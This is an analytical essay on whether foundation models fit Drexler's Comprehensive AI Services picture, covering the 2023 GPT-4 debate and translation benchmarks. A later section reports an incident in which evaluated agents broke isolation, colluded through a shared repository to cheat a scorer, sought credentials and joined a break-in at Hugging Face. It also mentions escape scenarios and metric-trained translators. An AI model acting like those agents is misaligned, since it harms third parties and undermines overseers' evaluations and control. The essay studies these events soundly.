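# General-purpose foundation models and the Comprehensive AI Services picture

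## What the 2019 report claimed and what foundation models are

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which a large collection of AI systems, each doing its own tasks, is generally intelligent as a whole, though no single system needs to be. Eric Drexler developed the model at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while he was at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. He was responding to researchers who studied the long-run dangers of AI, who then tended to imagine a single "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) that pursues goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler thought that ordinary AI research and development could provide everything useful about such an agent, more directly and with less danger.

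Since then, AI developers have converged on a few very large models, each trained on vast amounts of text and other data and used for many purposes. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a translation tool may all run on the same network. This appears to count against CAIS. The same history may also support CAIS, because customers still mostly ask for a translation, a summary or a piece of code. On a third reading, the services have stayed distinct, but the generality that matters for safety has moved into the model they share. Choosing between these readings requires a careful look at what the 2019 report claimed.

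### Services and the making of services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person who wants a lift home or a spacecraft design, or another program. Services are typically meant to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", so the work has a defined output, limited resources and an end.

Much of the safety argument depends on those bounds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would find it useful to preserve themselves and gather resources. Drexler replied that this holds for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system with a small job to finish gains nothing from acquiring power, and trying to would waste the time and computation that its developers want it to save.

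The collection's general intelligence comes from one service, which develops new services. If the collection can build whatever it lacks, it can in principle meet any request, though no single service can do everything. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico that January, that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI. The collection can also improve itself without any service rewriting itself. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing and testing networks, and each advance speeds up the next. This feedback runs through a whole research community and does not have to occur within a single machine.

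Drexler separates the development of a service from its application. People learn and perform with the same brain, but AI developers can train a system, freeze it and release a fixed version that does its work without learning anything further. He expected this separation to last for practical reasons. A program that designs aircraft parts doesn't need the tools used to develop AI. Developers can use far more data and computation to make a system than it will need for a typical job, and they can pool the experience of many deployed copies, as when a car maker learns from millions of miles of driving a day. Perhaps most important, in his view, testers can thoroughly examine a stable product with a specific purpose before anyone relies on it.

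### Task-space

Near the end of the report, Drexler describes task-space, a space of many dimensions in which every possible task is a point and similar tasks are close together. A service covers a region of this space, like a tile. A more general service is a larger tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet.

He meant this partly as a way of thinking and partly as a suggestion for engineers. Neural networks already turn images, sentences and products into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers (vectors) arranged so that similar things lie near one another. A common measure of nearness between two vectors q and k is cosine similarity:

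cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The value is close to 0 for two randomly oriented vectors in a space of many dimensions, and it rises towards 1 as the vectors align. If q represents a task and each available service has its own k, a system can compare q with every k and pass the task to the service whose k is closest. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, was already using a fast search of this kind to recommend products from billions of items.

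When no existing service can handle a task, Drexler proposes using systems that train new services on demand. These systems cover a wide range of tasks, but they are slow and resource-intensive on first use because training requires data and computation. Behind them is a still broader and more resource-intensive layer of systems that carry out AI research. In this picture, the breadth of any one service matters rather little. Narrow services can together cover the whole range of tasks, so long as each task reaches the right one, and this eases the pressure to build ever more general individual models.

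### Expectations that could fail

Much of this is a way of describing AI, so it is hard to refute. But Drexler also said how he expected AI to develop, and events can provide evidence against those expectations.

The boldest claim concerns generality, which he called "a challenge, not a default". He expected diminishing returns from extending one system across the full range of human knowledge, and he found it hard to imagine what generalization by a single system could mean on that scale. This view is compatible with some success by general models, since returns can diminish and still stay large for a long time, and a model that handles many language tasks well does not yet cover everything people know. It would be much harder to reconcile with a single model that kept outperforming specialists in one field after another.

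Drexler based this expectation on how loosely different fields of knowledge are connected. Organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations have little to do with one another, so different people learn them separately and at the same time. He argued that loosely coupled bodies of knowledge likewise call for loosely coupled learning in machines. I think the step from people to machines is the weak one, as he concedes that people have to divide up learning partly because they learn slowly. A network that can read every textbook does not face that limit in the same form. The report also offers some support for the opposite case. In discussing translation, he expects a module for chemistry textbooks to gain from models trained on mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to gain from both chemistry and general history. He concludes that the best boundaries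 between specialists would be soft. How soft is an empirical question, and if the overlaps are useful enough, it makes sense to train on everything together.

Drexler also wrote that it would be surprising if any one architecture (the way a network's parts are connected) turned out to be optimal for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Networks that recognized faces differed in design from networks that classified images, and both differed from networks that played Go. He was equally sceptical of training one undifferentiated system on all such tasks at once, since researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. One of these doubts could prove wrong without the other. Developers might use one architecture for every task and still train a separate network for each, which would leave CAIS largely intact.

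The expectation about testing depends on the product being stable and having a specific purpose. Freezing a system makes it stable but does not give it a specific purpose, and testers who do not know what a system is for cannot easily decide when they have tested enough.

Finally, Drexler held that a system can know a great deal about the world and still do only a bounded task, with machine translation as his main example. He also made the stronger claim that competence far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". Skills outside the task use resources, he argued, so an optimization that accounts for resource use will remove them. An efficient path-planning system will therefore never translate, just as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. The two claims need different evidence. Watching a system do its job shows whether it keeps to the task, but checking the second claim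 requires testing the system for abilities that nobody asked it to use.

### Room for general systems

None of this forbids general systems. Tiles may be large, and Drexler describes the systems he expects as differentiated but not necessarily narrow. His case for centralized learning even gives a reason to build big. If N self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time one car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the cost of training. He had in mind many agents with similar tasks, but the arithmetic extends to different tasks. Let sᵢ be the cost of training service i from scratch, P the cost of training one shared model, and aᵢ the cost of adapting that model to service i. Sharing is then cheaper whenever

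P < Σ (sᵢ − aᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the services. With enough services and cheap adaptation, even an enormous P pays for itself, provided the adapted systems are good enough. The report contains a hint of the same idea: a system searching task-space for a service might find only a near match, and developers could take that trained network as a starting point for further training.

Parts of the framework are so flexible that it is hard to say what would count against them. A complete CAIS would include a service that coordinates all the others behind one seamless interface, so a user might mistake the whole system for a single general agent. Drexler also grants that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that people could use the services to build such agents.

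Drexler was giving advice as well as describing, and the slides include the phrase "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If the industry builds something else, the description is wrong, but the advice to build from separate, testable parts may still be good. It would lose one of its attractions, though. Drexler thought it fortunate that the safer course matched the direction AI development was already taking, because developers would then adopt it more readily.

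### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. For a long time, developers working on language tasks usually needed people to label the examples by hand, and the expense limited how much data they could use.

Pretraining on unlabelled data avoids the expense. The developer takes ordinary text and trains the network to predict a hidden word from the words around it, or each next word from those before. The right answers are already in the text, so this method, known as self-supervised learning, can use as much text as anyone can collect. To predict words well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and patterns of argument, which are useful for the other tasks developers usually want it to do. The resulting network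 is called the base model.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular task or behavior, such as answering customers' questions politely. It changes the parameters and usually costs a small fraction of what pretraining does. With prompting, the parameters stay the same, and the model responds to the user's description of the task in words, which may include a few examples. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the language model GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. Its developers at OpenAI had neither trained it specifically to adapt this way nor expected it to.

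The computation used in training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. Drexler estimated that training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the image and speech recognition systems he considered and about 10²¹ for a translation system. A machine that a laboratory could buy for $150,000 in 2017 ran at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at full speed it would take about three hours to train one of the recognition systems and twelve days to train the translation system. A developer could imagine repeating that much training for each new service.

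### The foundation model

Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, named this new kind of system the foundation model. They defined it as any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that developers can adapt to a wide range of further tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected the term because it did not convey that these systems are unfinished. A foundation model serves as the common basis from which people make task-specific models, which is closer to CAIS than the popular image of a machine that does everything.

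"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" also describes a longer history of what it calls homogenization. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning in the 2010s let them share an architecture, and foundation models let them share the trained model itself. By 2021 nearly all the best language systems were adapted from a handful of models such as BERT, which Google used as one of the signals in its search engine. An improvement to a base model could benefit every system built on it, and a defect could spread in the same way.

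Bommasani and colleagues also give evidence that bears on the doubt about a single architecture. By 2021 researchers were applying similar designs, all based on the Transformer (an architecture that makes good use of parallel hardware), to text, images, speech, tables, protein sequences, organic molecules and reinforcement learning. This shows that the variety of architectures Drexler saw around him was a poor guide to the next few years, though it does not show that the Transformer is "optimal" for each use, to take the 2019 report's word. On testing, Bommasani and colleagues remark that it is easier to reason about the social effects of a specific system with specific users than about those of a foundation model, which people may adapt to many unforeseen uses.

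Drexler's timing was unlucky. He wrote and circulated the text in pieces between December 2016 and November 2018, and the institute published it in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. According to Bommasani and colleagues, self-supervised language modelling was a subfield of language research before 2019, and the rest of the field built on it afterwards. The report therefore records what a well-informed observer expected just before this change. Drexler revisited those expectations in 2023.

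In CAIS terms, pretraining belongs to development, and the prompted or fine-tuned system is the service. Much of the 2019 picture still applies, including the central training effort, the shared cost and the release of fixed versions. But a prompt removes nothing from the base model, so a system prompted to summarize contracts still contains the model's knowledge of chemistry and French. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, but ordinary fine-tuning does not penalize the network for keeping skills the new task doesn't use. The cost pressure that was supposed to remove those skills is therefore weak, unless the developer also tries to make the model smaller.

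## The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 is a service, a tool or an agent

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Readers of Drexler's report disagreed about how well it described GPT-4. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studied trends in AI, thought the report needed an update but might still be right at its core. A critic who replied to him thought AI was moving towards the single agent that Drexler had argued against. Drexler found that his abstract model fitted quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

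### Barnett's update

Barnett's main complaint was that Drexler's report had left out foundation models. The report gave him the impression, which he allowed Drexler may not have intended, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using the least computation that would do the job. Automation would spread gradually from the tasks that are cheapest to automate to the most expensive, until it began to speed up AI research itself. With a foundation model, developers instead pay most of the cost once, at the start, and can then adapt the model to many tasks at about the same time.

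Drexler and Barnett also meant different things by "general intelligence". Drexler used it for what the whole collection of services can do, and Barnett for the ease with which one large model transfers its knowledge to almost any task, much as a person does in a new job.

He was less sure how sudden the change would be. Generality had grown smoothly from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expected it to keep growing with scale. But he guessed that a model that could do almost everything people do would need only five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute than one that could automate a few valuable tasks. If the true figure was five, he expected a fast transition. His forecast depends heavily on that guess, which was an impression from about a year of results.

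Barnett also expected very few companies to supply the base models, since a developer that trained with a hundredth of the leader's computation would have practically no customers. This probably does not count against CAIS, which concerns how work is divided among systems, because one company can own them all. Another participant in the discussion remembered Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the entire collection of services on one floor of a DeepMind building. Barnett agreed that the framework allowed such concentration and said that foundation models made it nearly certain.

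He still expected specialized systems, because smaller models cost less to run, so he thought AI services would remain but developers would make them differently. He also noted that descendants of a common model could inherit its flaws.

Participants in the discussion also considered who would find all the uses for a general model. If the AI itself did this, the result would be hard to distinguish from an AI-planned economy. If the developer did it, the company would need products for thousands of uses, and its teams would start to resemble separate firms. Outside businesses could do it instead, but some would set the model up to act autonomously, as people were already trying to do with GPT-4. A market of AI services can therefore include agents even if the company selling the base model never builds one.

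### One model, many copies

Barnett had given Drexler credit for predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge, unified system. The critic disagreed, arguing that everyone had always assumed AI systems could be copied, so the number of copies did not settle the dispute. The critic thought the relevant fact was that all the copies of ChatGPT had the same weights, the same memories and largely the same values, and that they all received each upgrade. Drexler had also depicted a modular world in which people combine AI services like ordinary software products, whereas the critic saw three big laboratories with three big models.

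The critic also preferred a scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had sketched in 2017. In it, one laboratory builds an opaque neural-network system that conceals some of its growing abilities and escapes control. Barnett replied that the opacity of neural networks was already obvious in 2017 and that he had seen no significant evidence of hidden plotting in real training runs. This part of the argument was unlikely to be settled, because, as another participant pointed out, it is hard to judge a forecaster from a list of hits and misses without comparing them with rivals. Barnett added that people rarely make predictions clear enough to score.

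The claim about copies is easier to examine. A running model's behavior depends on its weights and on its context, meaning the prompt and everything else it has received or written so far. Leaving aside the randomness in how a model picks words, we can write

y = f(θ, c)

where y is the output, θ the weights and c the context. Copies have the same θ, but each has its own c. A chess program that plays against itself uses one set of weights for both sides, and each side chooses moves to defeat the other. So identical weights are not enough to make one agent. The copies' "same memories" are also limited to what the model learned in training. A copy that is helping a lawyer in Leeds has no record of what another copy told a student in Lima.

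The critic had anticipated part of this objection. Prompts did supply some of a model's values in 2023, but the critic expected training to fix more of them in the weights, partly because companies were already trying to do this. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a value can be the same in every copy and still refer to the copy that holds it. If training gives each copy a strong tendency to complete its own task, copies with competing tasks will work against each other. To act as one agent, they would need to favor the same outcome in the world.

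One participant in the discussion reported that GPT-4 could recognize a violation in its own rule-breaking output when shown it in a new session, without the prompt that had provoked it. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates how a change in context can lead two copies of a model to disagree.

### Selling a model as a service

Barnett answered the critic that GPT-4 did not plot or coordinate with other instances of itself to achieve long-term goals. He called it a bounded service, exactly what Drexler had described. The critic replied that OpenAI sold it that way for business reasons, and that this had little to do with the model's underlying nature.

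The dispute was partly about terminology, because a system can be both a service and an agent. A system that customers pay to do bounded tasks is a service in Drexler's sense, however it works internally. A human accountant provides a service and is also an agent, and Drexler's framework explicitly allows task-focused agents as components. People usually call a system a tool when a person decides on each step, and an agent when the system chooses its own steps towards a goal.

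The same trained model can act as a service, a tool or an agent. It can translate a page for a customer, or suggest lines of code that a programmer accepts or rejects. A short program can also feed the model's output back to it, connect it to other software and let it continue until it reaches some goal. In 2023 hobbyists were already doing this with Auto-GPT, a program that called GPT-4 repeatedly. The way a company sells a model is therefore good evidence of how people use it now, but not of what they could soon do with it. Barnett was right about GPT-4 as most people used it in 2023, but his point depended on a way of deploying it that developers could change without training a new model.

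His argument about modularity was stronger. Human assistants can be highly general, yet human work is divided into specialized jobs, so a general GPT-4 does not imply an undivided AI economy. This seems correct about the division of labor, but it offers less support for the idea that the parts would be independent. Human workers have separate upbringings and interests, and no employer can change the dispositions of a million of them with one update.

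### What Drexler revised

In 2023 Drexler went back over most of the report, commenting section by section. He had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services, and acknowledged that one general technology now provided many distinct services. But developers still adapted it to particular tasks through further training and prompts, which improved its performance and reliability and lowered its cost. He concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". A network already trained on English and some chemistry is a better starting point for a chemistry assistant than an untrained network.

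Drexler now described the task focus of such systems as "flawed, but bounded", which is much weaker than his 2019 claim that abilities far from the task would be "reliably absent".

Drexler also wrote that language models undercut his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)". In the 2019 report, he had argued that a general agent would need all the varied functions that CAIS spreads across many services, and that packing them into one system only hides the complexity. Anyone who proposed such an agent therefore had to explain how it would work. Language models supplied at least part of an explanation, because a single training process produces a wide range of functions without engineers having to design and connect each one.

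Some of the argument still holds. If a company connects a translation service to a fact-checking service, engineers can read what passes between them. When one network does both jobs, any similar division of work happens in its internal calculations, which are much harder to inspect. Drexler had made this point about opacity in 2019, and it remains valid despite the success of language models. He also noted that practical applications increasingly combined language models with other models and software. By then, he thought it was less apt to picture task-space as a flat collection of services, each available to be matched to a request. More stable patterns of delegation, with models in defined roles, seemed to him closer to what developers were building.

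Drexler was less reassuring about agents than Barnett. He still saw no persuasive case for building powerful unitary agents, but language models had led him to think they might be easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. He warned that a model able to represent many kinds of people could readily attempt the worst behavior researchers had feared from agents, whether or not that behavior was rational for it.

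He observed that language models learned a great deal about the world with little or no learning through action, which made him less concerned about AI being trained extensively by trial and error in human-like environments. That was a fair description of how GPT-4 acquired its general knowledge. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to act, for example by using a computer over many steps, so his observation is now less reassuring.

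Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models and eventually function much like general agents that serve their users. He and the critic could therefore have agreed on much of what a future customer would see. They disagreed about how the underlying system would be structured and whether that structure would make it easier to supervise.

### Characters, role play and institutions

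All three accounts classify the model itself. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed separating the model from the characters that appear in its text. A network that learns to predict text has to continue the words of a saint, a swindler or a chess player equally well, and its training does not reward it for achieving any of their aims. Janus called the network a simulator and the characters simulacra. On this view the network is not an agent, though a simulacrum may behave like one.

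If this is right, identical weights do not imply identical values, since the same network can produce characters who disagree. But this describes a base model better than the finished product. Drexler reported that the GPT-4 base model drifted rapidly away from any particular persona, whereas ChatGPT had a preferred and stable one. Developers deliberately create that persona through further training, then run it in a very large number of conversations. The critic was discussing ChatGPT, where the claim of "same values" is more plausible than it would be for the base model.

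Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023). One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier replies. Ordinary words such as "believes" and "intends" can therefore describe the character a chatbot plays while implying too much about the system that produces that character.

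A chatbot that plays a character desperate to avoid being switched off may not have that desire itself, but it can still do harm if it can send emails or move money. Drexler likewise wrote that language models can role-play as, and hence become, systems that pursue goals. For safety, whether the role persists and what the system can access often matter more than whether there is a "real" agent behind the role.

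A third alternative is to stop comparing large models to minds. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. This echoes Drexler's complaint that researchers think of intelligence too much in terms of individual creatures. The comparison works well when a person asks a model to summarize what others have written. It is less helpful when a model runs for days and takes thousands of actions that no person chose, since a library does not act on the contents of its books.

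### Fine-tuned versions with different owners

Barnett and his critic discussed betting on how AI would develop. The critic said the world would look somewhat like Drexler's forecast if different companies owned millions of different fine-tuned versions of the biggest language models. The critic did not expect this to happen, and had seen it only among smaller models such as Llama and Falcon, whose weights anyone could download.

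Part of this later happened. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3, so outside organizations could adapt a very large model and keep the result. The following month OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, then its leading model. It is less clear that these customers own the result. They choose the training examples and decide how to use the adapted version, but the weights stay on OpenAI's computers, and customers cannot inspect them or move them elsewhere.

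The prediction was therefore more accurate about ownership than about variety. Many of the strongest models have remained under their developers' control. Differently adapted versions of large models exist, but customers can often get the behavior they want from a prompt instead. Such an ecosystem has many services but far fewer independent foundation models.

### Whether copies coordinate

Barnett called it speculative to say that copies of GPT-4 would have no factions or power struggles, because nobody had yet watched groups of them work together. The critic agreed that there was too little agent-like activity to observe, but expected that more capable systems would still not form factions. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 produced far more evidence than either of them had in 2023.

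OpenAI was evaluating tens of thousands of AI agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many agents had mistakenly received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Some discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software repository, and their joint efforts to cheat the evaluation led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 records of the agents' activity for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three worked at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

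Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 had joined the break-in. The agents divided up work, reserved shared resources and vetoed one another's plans. One important coordinator issued around a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. The researchers judged that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

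Some agents risked ruining their own chances in the evaluation to run experiments whose results might help others. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently gave in after another agent pressed it to keep its word. An agent that had invented one type of experiment later abandoned its own attempt because it concluded that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn.

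The agents also failed to coordinate at times. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a request to leave it alone. After a case of accidental impersonation, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let readers check whether two messages came from the same sender. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

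The agents that Wijk and colleagues describe look more like a hastily formed organization than a single mind, which would not need to recruit its own parts or verify their signatures. This is close to Barnett's prediction that any takeover by a future GPT would probably involve a coalition of copies. The critic's expectation about factions was fairly accurate, though. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the break-in, more than 90% quickly joined, and there was little sign of agents taking help without giving any. The agents quarreled and made mistakes, but they did not split into rival camps.

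It is harder to say how much of this came from having the same weights. The agents with impossible tasks also all needed to get past the same automated scorer, and strangers with a common problem often cooperate. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in the short summary that shares the full report's title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents did not all run on one model. An internal OpenAI model was the main participant, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Identical weights were therefore unnecessary, although two models from one developer may well have picked up similar habits in training.

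The agents' written reasoning points to both explanations. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed an interest in learning about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. Their records also cover only agents that found the message board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched, so we cannot infer from these figures how often copies would cooperate in general.

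The incident also bears on Drexler's argument that developers can prevent collusion by using diverse systems with different roles and no memory of earlier dealings. In 2023 he added that communication between models and lasting memory were "strictly optional". OpenAI had tried to keep its agents from communicating, but they found a way to do so and used the repository as a shared memory. A participant in the 2023 discussion had warned that isolation fails if a model can reach information that other instances have stored. The incident shows that someone has to enforce the conditions Drexler relied on, though it was not a fair test of his full proposal because the agents were so alike.

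His argument about bounded tasks looks weaker too. Each agent had one task and a limited budget, so by the 2019 reasoning it should have had little use for extra resources. Yet 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, according to the same analysis. If an agent can't complete its task the intended way and has budget left, it has no obviously better use for its effort than seeking those resources.

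## Machine translation, the report's own example of a service

Drexler's main example of a bounded service is machine translation. A translation system receives a text, returns it in another language, and stops, whereas many of OpenAI's agents looked for resources well outside the tasks they had received. Translation is a fair test of his framework because the technology has changed a great deal since 2019, and the results of a long series of public contests show how different kinds of system performed.

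### A narrow job that needs wide knowledge

Drexler described a translation system as a function that turns one string of characters into another. Each job is a separate episode, so he saw little point in modelling the system as an agent with preferences about the future of the world.

One way to constrain an AI system is to limit what it knows. Drexler thought this could work for some tasks, but a general translator has to handle any kind of text. It needs to know about sport to translate a match report and about human motives to translate a novel. He expected developers to have strong incentives to keep adding knowledge, with no obvious stopping point.

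The bounds therefore have to come from training that rewards good translations and penalizes wasted computation. Nobody has to write a formal definition of translation, because the examples, scoring method and resource limits define the job implicitly. So a system trained differently may not have the same bounds, even if customers use it for the same job.

Drexler left open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect. He also warned that similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. He thought the danger depended on how people applied broad knowledge, and he used translation as evidence that they could apply it safely.

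### Twelve language pairs in one network

His technical examples came from Google. By 2016 the company had trained neural networks on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the quality of their translations was approaching that of "average human translators". Each network normally translated a single language pair in one direction. Google supported more than 100 languages, so translating between every pair in both directions would have required about 10,000 networks. Translating only into and out of English would have required more than 200.

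Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, described a simple alternative. They mixed the training data for several language pairs and put a marker at the start of each input sentence to name the target language. They left the network's design unchanged, and it learned to identify the source language without a marker.

The researchers tried this on 12 language pairs that Google used in its products. The separate networks for each pair had 255 million parameters each, or about 3 billion in total. A single shared network with 255 million parameters (Drexler says 278 million) scored 5.6% lower on average on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. A shared network with 650 million parameters narrowed the average gap to 2.5%.

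Google trained the shared network with only about a twelfth of the computation needed to train the twelve specialists separately, with a modest loss of quality. In the earlier formula for shared training, P was roughly the computation needed to train one specialist, and each aᵢ was zero because the network needed no further training for any of the language pairs.

The loss varied by language, and the largest shared network was still about 7% worse than the specialist at translating English into Korean but slightly better at translating English into Spanish. Shared networks that combined languages only for translation into English beat the specialists in all eight comparisons. Drexler expected overlap between tasks to make boundaries "soft", and that overlap was already large enough to make sharing worthwhile.

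The same experiments contain a result that fits his framework less well. One network had learned to translate between English and Spanish and between English and Portuguese, but had seen no examples of Portuguese translated into Spanish. It could still translate Portuguese into Spanish, with a BLEU score of 24.75 compared with 31.50 for a specialist model. After the researchers trained it briefly on about a tenth as many Portuguese–Spanish examples as the specialist had seen, its score rose to 31.77. Developers later took a similar approach with foundation models on a larger scale.

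The network could translate from Portuguese to Spanish although nobody had trained it on that pair, which shows that a network can acquire abilities its training examples didn't require. This fits poorly with the claim that skills outside a system's task would be reliably absent. One could reply that this was still translation, and that the skill was much weaker between unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese, direct translation scored about half as well as going through English.

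Drexler was more interested in how the network represented meaning. Johnson and colleagues examined the vectors it produced while translating 74 sentences with equivalents in English, Japanese and Korean. The vectors mostly grouped by meaning, whatever the language. In another network, however, many of the vectors for translations between Portuguese and Spanish, a pair it had not been trained on, formed a separate group, and those translations tended to be worse. Drexler concluded that such networks encode meaning in a form largely independent of any particular language. If that is right, much of what a translator learns could be useful for other work with text, which makes it less natural to build translators separately.

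### The annual contests

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has held contests between translation systems for two decades. Its 2023 findings had the subtitle "LLMs are here but not quite there yet", where LLM stands for large language model. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) had the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet".

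By 2025 the organizers were looking for harder texts, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). They collected recent news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech, and for some of these categories they used software to select the passages likely to be hardest. They evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organizers added the other 24, mostly general language models.

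People judged translations in 16 language pairs. There were too many entries to judge them all, so the organizers first used automatic scores to cut the field to about 18 systems for each pair, with eight places reserved for small open models. For 14 pairs, bilingual evaluators marked each error as minor or major and gave the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, the organizers calculated scores from the number and severity of the errors. They then ranked the systems by average score and used a statistical test to decide which differences were meaningful.

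Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, did best overall. It came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Professional translators supplied translations for 15 pairs, and these reached the top group in only six. The human translations came from several agencies, without the repeated checking that a published book or legal document might receive, and the evaluators' taste may have affected the scores. The results therefore don't show that machines now translate better than a careful person with time to revise.

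The table shows human evaluators' scores from Kocmi and colleagues for eight of the language pairs. The last column shows the best of the systems that developers had trained further for translation.

| From English into | Professional translators | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best translation-trained system |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | Algharb, 88.4 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 87.1 |
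| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | CommandA-WMT, 34.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Wenyiil, 72.6 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 63.2 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Algharb, 85.7 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT, 80.2 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Algharb, 90.0 |

The specialists come close to Gemini in several widely used languages and beat it clearly in Chinese. They fall well behind in Icelandic and Estonian, which have far fewer speakers and less text to learn from. This is roughly the opposite of what one might expect from a market where specialists build the right tool for each neglected need. A general model can apply what it has learned elsewhere to a language with little data, as Google's shared network did on a smaller scale.

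In some languages, both the systems and the professional translators scored poorly. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, none of them reached 10 points, so the scores probably reflect the evaluation as much as the systems. The four evaluators agreed less on Maasai than on any other language pair with a published agreement figure.

In December 2025 Google began using Gemini for text in Google Translate, the product whose earlier networks Drexler had cited. Google's cloud service still offers separate translation models. Google has therefore kept translation as a distinct service, though one of its best-known versions now uses a general model.

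### Specialists made from general models

The specialist systems in the table differ from those available to Drexler in 2019. All but one of the outside teams in the 2025 contest used generative language models, usually starting with an existing open model such as Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma. Almost no team built a translator from scratch. Twenty-three trained their base model further, and eight relied on prompts alone.

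The older approach, a network built specifically for translation, had fallen far behind. Meta's NLLB scored 24.1 in Icelandic, less than a third of Gemini's score. It did much better in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, where it scored 75.6, statistically level with DeepSeek-V3, a general model about 200 times its size. So an older specialized model is still worth using in some cases, though Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri.

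Algharb is the strongest example in favor of specializing a general model. Its developers trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 on translations. It ranked alone in first place for English-to-Chinese translation, while a general Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 84.0. The comparison favors Algharb a little because Algharb chose among several candidate translations and the organizers had switched off the larger model's step-by-step reasoning. Evaluator agreement was also low for this language pair. Even so, Algharb probably translated better than the general model, which is about 17 times its size.

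Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT is smaller still, with 7 billion parameters, and was the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. Automatic scores overstated its quality. They ranked it first in every human-evaluated pair except Bhojpuri, but human evaluators often preferred other systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that some developers were training their models on the same kinds of score that the organizers used to rank them. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had used closely related scoring tools as the reward in training. Tencent has since released HY-MT1.5, a family of translation models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters.

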